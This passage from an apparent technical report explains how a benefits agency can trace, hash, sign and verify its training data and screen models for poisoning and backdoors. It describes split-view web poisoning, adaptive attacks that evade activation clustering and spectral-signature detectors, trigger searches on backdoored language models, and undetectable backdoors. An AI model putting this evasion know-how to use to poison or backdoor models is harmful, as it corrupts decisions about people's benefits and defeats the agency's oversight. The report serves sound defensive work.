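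*Notice of breaches* should be required whenever an intruder may have been able to write to the training data. A clause that covers only stolen data might not apply to someone who altered 100 records and took nothing. NCSC-NZ wants both direct suppliers and their own suppliers to report incidents when they discover them. The invented agency's contract with the firm that digitises paper files should therefore also bind any company that does typing for that firm. The notice should give the earliest date the intruder could have had access, because the agency needs it to work out which models are affected.

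*Retained snapshots* let the agency use its right to inspect training data even after the supplier has overwritten the working copy. The contract can require the supplier to keep the exact training data and code for each version of the model for as long as the agency uses that version, and for an agreed time afterwards. The supplier can hold the snapshot and give the agency only a signed list of hashes, which the agency could use to detect a later substitution. If the data is personal, the retention period must comply with data protection law.

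A supplier can give *audit access* without handing over the data. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could work at the supplier's premises and answer specific questions, such as which files changed between 3 April and 31 May. NCSC-NZ lists audit rights among possible contract terms, along with limits on the supplier's use of the agency's data for training and continuity of service requirements. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency should also ask for a fixed version and notice before any change. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a customer cannot restore an earlier hosted model once the provider stops serving it.

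A single benefits agency has little chance of getting all of this from a large language-model developer, but a central purchasing body that buys for the whole government has a better chance. If a supplier won't provide even an origin statement, NSA advises caution about using the model at all. The agency might then decide not to use the model in decisions about individual claims.

### Whether provenance only repeats the supplier's claims

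Provenance records depend on trust in whoever writes them. If the contractor writes that it scanned a claim from a paper file on 3 March, the agency has only the contractor's word for it. NSA acknowledges that provenance metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true. NCSC-NZ notes that hashes and signatures can show that data matches what the source published, but not that the source left it unaltered beforehand. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls the training environment can produce valid provenance for a poisoned training run.

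The objection is right about what happened before the data arrived, but much weaker for what happened afterwards. Of the nine fields for claim 4471, the agency relies on the council for only the source identifier and the labeller. It knows directly who sent the file, when it arrived, what its own programs did to it, and which snapshot and model it went into. An intruder inside the agency could falsify those entries too, so the agency should keep them in a separate system that cannot be changed from the accounts used to edit claims.

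A supplier's statement is also more useful when it can be compared with another record. Moreau and Missier's provenance model lets several parties describe the same entity in separate bundles, each with its own author and date, so a reader can judge where each description came from. If Council 12 states that it sent 4,200 claims in May and the agency's import program counted 4,160, somebody has to explain the missing 40. The council made its statement before anyone knew about the intrusion, so it could not have adjusted the number to fit.

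The agency can trace a supplier's records even if the supplier's descriptions of them are worthless. Suppose the contractor reports that an intruder entered its systems on 10 April, and the agency's receipt times show that 1,200 of the contractor's 100,000 records arrived on or after that date. The auditor can start with those 1,200 records without relying on the contractor's descriptions, but she will have to compare them with the paper files to find out which are false.

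## Using hashes, signatures and logs to show that data has not changed

An intruder who alters a claim may also be able to alter its "time last changed" entry. The agency can still detect the alteration by hashing the claim and comparing the result with an earlier hash, as long as somebody kept that earlier hash where the intruder could not reach it.

### From a file hash to record hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used US government standard, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the data is almost certainly identical.

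The simplest method is to hash a whole file. Suppose the invented agency hashed its 31 March snapshot on the day it made the copy. In June it can hash the stored copy again, and if the two hashes match, the file has not changed. If they differ, the agency knows that something changed, but not whether it was one claim or all one million. A file hash also can't show whether an intruder changed data between the March and May snapshots, because caseworkers change the data every working day and the hashes would differ anyway.

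Hashing each claim separately solves both problems. A million hashes take up 32 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can calculate them in seconds. The agency then matches the March and May lists by claim number. If the two hashes for a number differ, the claim changed. A number only in the May list belongs to a new claim, and a number only in the March list belongs to a deleted one.

### Fixing the format first

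A hash function works on bytes, so two copies of a claim with the same content can have different hashes. One program may write a date of birth as 03/04/1951 and another as 1951-04-03. A spreadsheet may drop the final zero from a weekly rent of 120.50. If a software upgrade swaps two columns in a set of a million claims, every claim's hash changes, and nobody will notice the 100 claims whose content has also changed.

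Before hashing anything, the agency has to set the order of the fields, the format of dates and numbers, the character encoding and how to write an empty field. It also has to mark where each field ends. Suppose a program runs the fields together, and a claim lists 1 child followed by a weekly income of 250. The program hashes "1250". If an intruder changes the claim to 12 children and an income of 50, the program hashes "1250" again and the change goes undetected. The formatting rules need a version number, because an auditor may have to reproduce the original hashes several years later.

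Hashes of short records can also leak personal data. An outsider who knows everything about a claim except its label can hash one version with "fraud" and one with "correct" and see which matches the original hash. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to each claim before hashing it and storing that number with the claim.

### Building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines all the record hashes into a single 32-byte value called the root. The agency puts the hashes in a fixed order, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. It repeats this until one hash remains. A million claims take twenty rounds, with blank entries bringing the total up to 2^20 (1,048,576). Changing any claim changes one hash at every level above it, including the root.

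An auditor who holds only the March root can check one claim without seeing the other 999,999. Suppose the agency shows her a copy of claim 4471 and says it was in the March snapshot. The agency also gives her the hash beside the claim's own hash at the bottom of the tree, then the hash beside their combined hash, and so on up to the root. There is one hash for each of the 20 levels, or 640 bytes in total. She hashes the claim, combines the result with each of the 20 hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, this exact version of the claim was in the snapshot. To deceive her, the agency would need a different claim that led to the same root, and nobody knows how to find one.

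The tree also speeds up the search for changed records. A program compares the roots of two trees and stops if they are equal. If they differ, it compares the two hashes below each root and continues only down the branches that differ. Finding one altered claim takes two comparisons at each of 20 levels, or 40 in all. Finding 100 altered claims takes at most 4,000, while comparing the full lists would take a million. The program doesn't need to read any claims until it has found the ones that differ.

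The tree no longer saves time when many records differ. The agency's 90,000 new or changed claims would affect nearly every branch, so comparing the lists directly would be about as quick. The tree is better suited to comparing two copies that should be identical, such as the stored March snapshot and its backup at another site.

Each claim needs a permanent place in the tree. If the agency inserts a new claim in the middle, every later claim shifts by one place and most of the hashes above them change. The agency can avoid this by adding new claims at the end and leaving a marked gap for each deleted one. It also has to rebuild the tree from the claims periodically, which means reading every row. Otherwise it could miss changes by an intruder who edits the database files directly, because those edits may bypass the program that updates the tree and leave the old hashes in place.

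### Signing the root and lodging it elsewhere

An intruder who can rewrite the claims can probably rewrite a root stored next to them. The agency therefore puts the root in a manifest, a signed list of what the snapshot contains. The manifest also gives the date, the number of claims, the hash of each file and the version of the formatting rules.

The agency creates a digital signature for the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes one character of the manifest, the check fails. NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which a future quantum computer should not be able to forge. This is sensible for a manifest that an auditor may need to rely on in ten years.

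A signature does not protect against an intruder who has stolen the private key or taken over the program that uses it. He could alter the March data, rebuild the tree, sign a new manifest with the old date and delete the original. Everything on the agency's systems would then be consistent. The agency can detect this only if it has already sent the hash of the original manifest to a log held by someone else, such as the national audit office. In June, an auditor can hash the manifest on the agency's system and look for that hash in the log. If the intruder replaced the manifest, the hash will not be there.

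The log's holder could cheat too. Transparency logs reduce that risk, and browser makers already rely on them to monitor the certificates that identify websites. Such a log stores its entries in its own Merkle tree. Anyone who saved the log's root last month can ask for a short proof that this month's log contains all the same entries in the same order, with any new ones at the end. A holder who had removed or changed an old entry could not produce that proof. Several organisations should save the roots and compare them, because a dishonest holder might otherwise show different logs to different people.

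NSA wants such a ledger to ensure that no single entity can manipulate the data undetected. A log run by the agency's own IT contractor under the same administrator accounts would not meet that aim. An outside holder of the log receives only 32 bytes per snapshot and learns nothing about the claimants.

If the agency lodged its March manifest on 31 March, it did so before the exposure window opened. In that case, this intruder did not alter any claim in model B's training data that still matches the manifest.

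### Where the scheme fails

A matching hash shows only that data has not changed since somebody hashed it. If a false "fraud" label entered claim 4471 on 9 May and the agency hashed the claim on 31 May, every later check will pass despite the false label. Hashing data earlier in the supply chain leaves less time for an undetected edit. If a council signed the hash of its monthly file as soon as it made the copy, a later check would reveal any edit made in the days before the upload. The check would not reveal an earlier edit in the council's own benefit system or a false statement by a claimant.

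Waiting before taking the final hash can help if somebody checks the data in the meantime. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) suggested this for Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots many developers use for training. It estimated that holding an English snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, and including corrections by trusted moderators, would increase the share of malicious edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. A benefits agency has no volunteer editors, so a delay would achieve much less there unless caseworkers used it to review new claims.

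Signing keys are hard to protect when programs sign automatically. The agency can keep its key in a hardware device that never reveals it, but an intruder who controls the connected computer can still use the device to sign. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a related attack from early 2026 on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Attackers compromised a component of the system that builds LiteLLM's releases and published a version that stole passwords and keys. If the build system signed releases automatically, the malicious version would have had a valid signature. Requiring a second person to approve each manifest makes such an attack harder. The outside log also helps, because two manifests for the same snapshot would both appear in it.

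Lawful corrections also cause mismatches. A caseworker who corrects a birth date changes the claim's hash just as an intruder would. With the signed ledger that NSA recommends, the agency can set aside every difference that matches a signed correction or a supplier's delivery. If 99.9% of the 90,000 new or changed claims matched, 90 would remain, few enough to check by hand. However, the agency would also wrongly set aside any changes that an intruder made through an account with automatic signing.

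The law may also require the agency to erase a claim. The agency can delete the claim and its random number but leave the old hash in the tree, so the remaining claims can still be checked against the March root. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses about the deleted claim against its hash.

### Web datasets that changed after publication

Innocent changes are a much bigger problem for data from the open web. Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and later users see different data.

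The researchers found that an attacker could spend $60 a year or less to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. They bought some of the expired domains and logged the incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers propose that the publisher list a SHA-256 hash of each image and that the user discard any image whose hash does not match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the publisher took the hashes before the attack. The publishers of six datasets added image hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. Three large datasets published after the paper first came out had no image hashes.

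Published hashes reveal changes only if they cover the data that could change and someone checks them. LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, which stay the same when the image itself changes. Two older collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, included image hashes. For each collection, researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked the hashes.

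Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, with a download of the same addresses in 2023. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would have discarded the other 62%, even though resizing an image or saving it in a new format is enough to cause a mismatch. One of the researchers, Florian Tramèr, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images would no longer match after a year, for harmless reasons such as a website redesign.

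Using a perceptual hash would keep more images, because it is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. However, the researchers rejected this option because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

A public body can mostly avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of its training data. The agency receives each council's file once, stores it and hashes it, and nothing the council does later affects that copy. Publishers of web datasets can rarely do this, because storing and distributing billions of images is expensive and raises privacy and legal problems.

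### Tying a model to its data

The agency can hash and sign a finished model in the same way as a snapshot. Anyone can then check that the model in service is the one the agency approved, so an intruder cannot replace it unnoticed. A signature on a bought model shows who published it but not whether it is safe, because a publisher can also sign a harmful model. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers found hidden code in about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The code ran on the computer of anyone who loaded one of them.

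A build attestation goes further by linking the model to its data. It is a signed statement of what went into a software build and what came out. For model B, it would give the root of the 31 May snapshot, the version of the training code and the hash of the finished model. SLSA and in-toto are established frameworks for these statements in ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither can represent the history of an AI system, in which a model may derive from several datasets and earlier models held by different organisations. An agency that trains one model on one snapshot has a simpler history to record.

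With ordinary software, an outsider can often verify an attestation by building the program again from the same source code and comparing the hashes. This rarely works for neural networks, because training is not exactly repeatable. The network starts from random numbers, and the program usually shuffles the records. Even if both are kept the same, rounding can differ between runs, because it depends on the order in which numbers are added. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and may not do them in the same order each time. Thousands of training steps can magnify these tiny differences.

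Two runs of the same training procedure can therefore produce different files, so a hash comparison can fail even when nobody has cheated. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a model's hash gives no evidence of whether the attested procedure produced the model.

The agency may be able to avoid this difficulty if model B is made of decision trees. Programs that build decision trees can often repeat a run exactly on the same machine, given the same software version, settings and record order. The agency could then retrain model B from the 31 May snapshot and compare the new model's hash with the original's. This takes one training run, and a match is stronger evidence than most methods can provide for neural networks.

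### Checking a neural network's training run

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a statistical test in 2023. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the test relies on a language model fitting examples unusually well for a short time after seeing them, which lets a verifier check whether the model learned from the declared data in roughly the declared order. Liu and Sharma found the test reasonably fast but unreliable when somebody had added undeclared data, because the declared data still leaves the expected traces. This is a serious weakness if an intruder inserts records at training time.

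A verifier can also check training by repeating small parts of it. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's numbers and settings, at the start and end of every 50-step segment of training. After each pass through the data, the trainer builds a Merkle tree over the checkpoints and publishes the root. A random draw then selects the segments the verifier will repeat. Because the draw happens after the root is published, the trainer cannot prepare those segments specially. The verifier checks the selected checkpoints against the root, reruns each segment on the declared data and compares the result with the trainer's.

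Even over 50 steps, the results do not match exactly. Nguyen and colleagues set the permitted error at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run. For the image classifier, the permitted error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the model's weights moved during the segment. Tampering that changes a segment only slightly can pass such a loose limit, yet the checks still rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs.

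If a trainer fakes a share *s* of the segments and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the trainer's chance of escaping detection is at most about (1 − *s*)^*k*. If the trainer fakes a tenth of the segments and the verifier repeats ten, that is 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs escaped detection, and the researchers calculate that the verifier would need to repeat 29 segments to catch 95%. The method rejected every run in which the trainer had secretly corrupted at least 10% of the labels, because that affected every segment. Tampering confined to a single segment is much harder to find, with a 1.5% to 12% chance of detection.

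The models had at most about 500,000 parameters. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model for comparison. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The researchers assume that the verifier follows the procedure honestly, and they did not test attackers who design their records to pass re-execution.

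Liu and Sharma's system adds less overhead and works on larger models. At every step, it records a hash of the data and compressed fingerprints of the model before and after. It signs each entry and incorporates the previous one into it, so removing an entry breaks the chain. The system also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. On a language model with 2 billion parameters split across two processors, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A verifier can check whether a particular record was part of the training.

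If an intruder added undeclared records to a single step, repeating 1% of steps would detect them about 1% of the time. The chance would rise to 63% if the records were spread over 100 steps, and to 92% if they were spread over 250. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the poisoning rates that earlier attacks needed.

The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the program that signs the entries. That program runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected mainly by deliberately obscure code. An intruder with full control of the agency's training server is the person most likely to break this assumption.

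### Proof without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. It could suit a supplier that refuses to show its training data, but proving every training step takes a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite zkDL, a system from 2025 that takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours, and most language models are far larger.

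*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper claims that each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps, and that checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Simplifying some of the arithmetic makes the proofs feasible but also makes the model slightly worse at predicting text.

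A much faster system, *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), does not prove the training steps. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 800 medical examples. They report that producing a proof took about 1.5 seconds and checking it took 1.1 seconds on a laptop. These figures need confirmation because the paper gives identical timings for adding layers and for adding datasets.

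A larger problem is that the proof does not seem to require the change in the model's parameters to have come from training on the dataset. It shows only that an authority signed a description of the dataset and that the provider correctly combined this description with the parameter change. Namazi and colleagues claim that this gives a statistical guarantee that the model learned from the dataset, but a provider could apparently fine-tune on other data and combine the result with the same signed description.

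| System | Models tested | Reported cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck | Up to 500,000 parameters | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | Honest verifier with the data; unpredictable choice of segments |
| Training Witnesses | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Trainer cannot forge the signing program |
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update | The cryptography is sound |
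| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language models with LoRA | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | The cryptography is sound and the simplified arithmetic is close enough |
| ZKPROV | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | About 1.5 seconds to prove | Provider really trained on the signed dataset |

Most agencies have no reason to buy any of these systems yet. If an agency trains a model itself, a signed snapshot and a saved copy of the training code are cheaper and let the agency repeat the whole run. The systems are more relevant to contracts with suppliers, where the agency cannot repeat the training.

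### Valid attestations for poisoned models

An intruder who controls the training server can add false records to the data in memory while the server signs an attestation naming the approved snapshot. The signature will be valid even though the attestation is false. Repeating some of the training steps, or proving that all of them were carried out correctly, is meant to detect this. NSA also recommends secure enclaves, areas of a processor that isolate a computation from the rest of the machine. They make the attack harder, although Namazi and colleagues note that attackers can still exploit side channels, such as the timing of an operation.

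Model B could also be poisoned even if everything in its attestation is true. If the false claims entered the dataset before 31 May, the agency included them when it built the tree and signed the manifest. The approved code then trained on the approved snapshot and produced the model named in the attestation. Repeating the training would reproduce the poisoned model, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the training program had run correctly on data containing the false claims. An auditor would have to examine the claims or the model's behaviour to discover that the claims are false. The 640-byte proof is then enough to show that the snapshot used to train model B contained the false version of claim 4471.

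## Screening data and models for signs of tampering

Signatures cannot reveal false claims, so the agency also has to screen its claims and models, usually without knowing of any intrusion. Until 20 June, nobody at the agency had reason to suspect the 90,000 new or changed claims more than the other 910,000.

### Checks on incoming data

Rule checks are the cheapest way to screen data. A program holds back any claim with an impossible or contradictory entry, such as a child older than the parent. A rule that rejects out-of-range values would have stopped the 37-row attack by Pleiter and colleagues if it had run on the database as well as the claim form. In joint guidance from May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the NSA and their partners recommend filtering the data again before every training run, which gives the agency a chance to catch records altered after they arrived.

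Counting the records from each supplier can reveal insertions and deletions. Council 12 sends about 4,200 claims a month, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 65 (the square root of 4,200), so an extra 100 claims would barely stand out. Checking the count against the council's own total is much more sensitive.

An intruder who needs 100 false claims may well copy a real one and vary a few details. Ordinary hashes can't find these near-copies. The joint guidance suggests fuzzy matching and clustering, which group records that are similar but not identical. A million claims form about 500 billion pairs, so a program would normally compare only claims that share something, such as a postcode or a bank account. Genuine claims can also look alike. For example, tenants of one housing association have the same landlord, similar addresses and often the same rent.

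Label rates can expose a stolen caseworker account. Suppose caseworkers refuse 5% of claims on average and one of them decides 400 claims in a month. She would refuse about 20, and usually between 11 and 29. If an intruder used her account to refuse 40 more claims as fraudulent, her total would be about 60. But an intruder who spread 100 false labels over 50 accounts would add only two to each, and every total would look normal. A caseworker who specialises in suspicious cases will also have a legitimately high rate, so the agency should compare her rate with her own in earlier months as well as with her colleagues' rates.

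### Comparing one source with the others

A distribution test measures whether the values in a column have shifted by more than chance would explain. The chi-squared test is a common one for data in categories. The agency counts the claims in each category (*O*, for observed), works out how many it would expect from past data (*E*), and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Suppose an intruder raises the rent in 100 of Council 12's 4,200 claims, moving each claim from the second band to the third.

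| Weekly rent | Usual share | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £80 | 20% | 840 | 840 |
| £80 to £119 | 30% | 1,260 | 1,160 |
| £120 to £159 | 30% | 1,260 | 1,360 |
| £160 or more | 20% | 840 | 840 |

The two middle bands each contribute 100² / 1,260, or 7.9, so χ² is 15.9. With four bands, a value that high would occur by chance about once in 800 tests. If the agency pooled all 90,000 new or changed claims, the same 100 alterations would give a χ² of only 0.7, and a higher value would occur by chance 86% of the time. Testing each supplier separately is therefore far more sensitive, but it requires many more tests. An agency that checks 20 columns for 50 suppliers runs 1,000 tests a month and should expect about one result as high as Council 12's by chance.

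The next step is to check whether other councils' claims shifted in the same month. A general rise in rents would move claims into higher bands almost everywhere, so a widespread shift points to drift. A shift in Council 12 alone could still be innocent, perhaps because a large local landlord raised its rents, and a phone call to the council may confirm whether that happened.

An intruder inside the agency could alter every council's claims at once, which would look like national drift. To check for this, the agency can run the same test on the councils' original files. Real changes in rents will appear in both those files and the agency's database, while tampering inside the agency will appear only in the database. None of these tests will catch an intruder who raises 100 rents and lowers 100 others so that each band's total stays the same.

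The agency also has to decide who investigates. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, classes drift as a performance failure and data poisoning as a security vulnerability. Different teams would probably handle the two, so the data scientists who watch for drift need a rule for passing unexplained shifts to the security team.

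### Planted control records

A control record is an invented claim whose correct entries and label the agency stores on a separate system. The agency sends control records through the same supply chain as real claims, and a program regularly compares them with the stored copies. An invented claim has no claimant to report a change of address or rent, so any difference is either an error or tampering. False alarms should be rare, unlike with most other methods in this section.

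The chance of catching an intruder depends on how many records he alters. If *c* of *N* records are controls and he alters *m* at random, the chance that he hits at least one control is about 1 − (1 − *c*/*N*)^*m*. With 1,000 controls in a million claims, the agency would have a 98% chance of catching someone who altered 4,000 records, but only a 10% chance if he altered 100. A 95% chance of catching someone who altered 100 records would take nearly 30,000 controls.

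Planting controls in the small groups that an attacker might target is more efficient. In one group of 50 claims, an intruder deleted 41 of the 45 that caseworkers had cleared. If the agency had added ten cleared controls to that group, an intruder who deleted 41 of the 55 cleared claims at random would have removed about seven controls.

Invented claims used as controls do not detect an intruder who only inserts records, because he never touches the existing ones. They also fail against an insider who knows which claims are invented. The agency must block payments on the invented claims and exclude them from training and official statistics. If the training program reads the list of invented claims to exclude them, an intruder who controls that program can read the list too.

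### Detectors that use the trained model

Before a neural network assigns a label to a record, its inner layers turn the record into a list of numbers, called a representation or activations. Poisoned and clean records with the same label often get it for different reasons, for instance because the network responds to the trigger in the poisoned record and to the ordinary entries in the clean one. Their activations may therefore differ even when the records look alike.

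*Activation clustering* looks for two groups among records with the same label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a network on the suspect data, ran every training record through it and saved the activations from the last hidden layer. For each label, they compressed the activations to ten dimensions and used a standard clustering program to split them in two. The program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so they needed a way to tell whether one was poisoned. Their most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the records in that cluster. If the new network gave most of those records a different label from the recorded one, the cluster was probably poisoned.

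With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. The method made no mistakes on road signs or film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images, without the network, was only 58.6% accurate. In these tests, however, 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned. If 250 of the benefits agency's million claims were false, a program that must split the claims in two would be more likely to separate, say, pensioners from people of working age than false claims from genuine ones.

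Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined Chen and colleagues' suggested shortcut, which scores how well the two clusters separate. The scores for clean and backdoored image sets overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than backdoored ones.

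*Spectral signatures* give each record its own score. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start by training a network on the suspect data. For all records with the same label, they take the representation *R*(*x*) from a late layer and subtract the average representation *R̄*. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. The score is the squared projection on that top singular direction:

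score(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

If the poisoned records all lie to one side of the honest ones, the line from one group to the other tends to become the direction of greatest variation, and the poisoned records score highest. The user estimates the most poisoned records a label could contain, removes 1.5 times that many of the top-scoring records from every label, and retrains the model.

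Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In many runs the method removed all of them. In the worst run in their main results, 57 of 250 remained, yet after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%. By design, the method also removes clean images. A user who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 in all, so at least 3,500 must be clean.

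The paper also proves that the method is certain to work if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of a label's records and *σ*² limits the variance within each group. For this guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11*σ* apart when 5% of the records are poisoned and about 155*σ* apart when 250 in a million are. The method can succeed with less separation, but the proof gives little reassurance to an agency looking for a few hundred poisoned records.

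An attacker who knows about these detectors can design poison to avoid them. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) built two such adaptive attacks, which make the representations of poisoned and clean images much more alike. They compared these with older attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images by default.

| Attack | Poison removed: spectral signatures | Poison removed: activation clustering | Clean images removed: spectral signatures | Clean images removed: activation clustering |
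|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.0% | 100.0% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Blended pattern | 53.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Patch with correct labels | 94.4% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive, blended | 13.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

A stronger detector called SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of the six older attacks while discarding 0.2% of clean images. It removed 6.9% of the poison from one adaptive attack and none from the other. The adaptive attacks became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used many more poisoned images, such as 1,000, so an attacker who needs only a few records has an advantage here too.

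Researchers have kept using the spectral score despite these failures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code. In its tests, every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

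The detection rates for images may not hold for a table of claims. Decision trees have no hidden layers, so an agency that uses them would have to train a separate neural network on the same claims to get representations. The calculated trigger in *CatBack*, the 2025 attack on tables, could be particularly hard to spot this way. Changes that push a row towards the attacker's chosen class probably also bring its representation closer to those of untampered rows in that class.

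### Searching for the trigger

For each possible output, a trigger search looks for a small change to the input that produces that output whatever else the input contains. The search needs the model but not the training data, so an agency can also use it on a purchased model if the supplier provides the model file. Neural Cleanse (2019) is the best-known method for images.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports the most recent test on language models, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a set of one to ten text strings that all had to appear in the input. The search program PICCOLO proposed strings that might be part of the trigger. Kaneko put these strings into sample inputs, recorded whether the backdoored model gave its planted response, and trained a second model on the results to recognise the trigger.

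With one or two strings, this took no more examples than when Kaneko supplied the correct answers. With three to eight strings, it took about three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed to get within 5% error using 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed. Kaneko also gave the search the exact response that the trigger would produce, which an auditor would not have.

A benefits model has only a few possible outputs, so the auditor would not have to guess which one an attacker wanted. A table also has far fewer possible triggers than free text. If a claim has 50 columns and the agency divides each column's values into ten ranges, there are 19.6 million ways to choose three columns and a range for each. Trying each combination on 100 sample claims takes about 2 billion predictions, or just over half an hour at a million predictions per second. This search would find a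 crude trigger in three columns but probably miss one that depends on exact amounts or spreads small changes over the whole row.

Models that nobody has attacked can also contain patterns that work like triggers, as the title of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* suggests, so a search that finds one does not prove tampering. In a benefits model, a combination such as a rent and an income that outside records both confirm may lower the score for good reason. The auditor still has to trace the training claims with that combination to their source.

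### How many flagged records are really altered

Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is better than either method in the table did against most of the attacks. Suppose also that the agency's dataset contains 250 altered claims, all among the 90,000 that are new or changed.

| | Whole dataset | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Records screened | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |
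| Altered records flagged (95% of 250) | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Clean records flagged (1%) | 9,997.5 | 897.5 |
| Total flagged | 10,235 | 1,135 |
| Share of flagged records that are altered | 2.3% | 21% |

If staff need ten minutes to check each flagged claim, the whole dataset takes about 1,700 hours and the exposure window about 190. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and the result improves only because the window contains fewer clean claims to flag by mistake. But the agency doesn't know the window until it discovers an intrusion, so routine screening is closer to the first column.

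The total number of flags is a poor indicator of whether anyone has tampered with the data. If the detector's real false-alarm rate were 1.02% instead of 1%, it would flag about 10,200 claims in a dataset that nobody had tampered with.

A second detector would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 10,235 flagged claims to about 326, and 69% of those would be altered. But two methods that use the same network's representations will tend to make the same mistakes, so it is more promising to combine one of them with a check on something else, such as which account last changed the record.

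The joint guidance recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training. Deleting every flagged record without checking it saves hours of work, but it could cause harm at a benefits agency, because people in unusual circumstances have unusual records. If a detector removes 40 of the 50 honest claims from a small group, the model has only 10 left to learn from, and 11 false claims would be enough to outnumber them.

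### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors evade any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. Using a secret key, the company can change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, can tell the model from an honest one.

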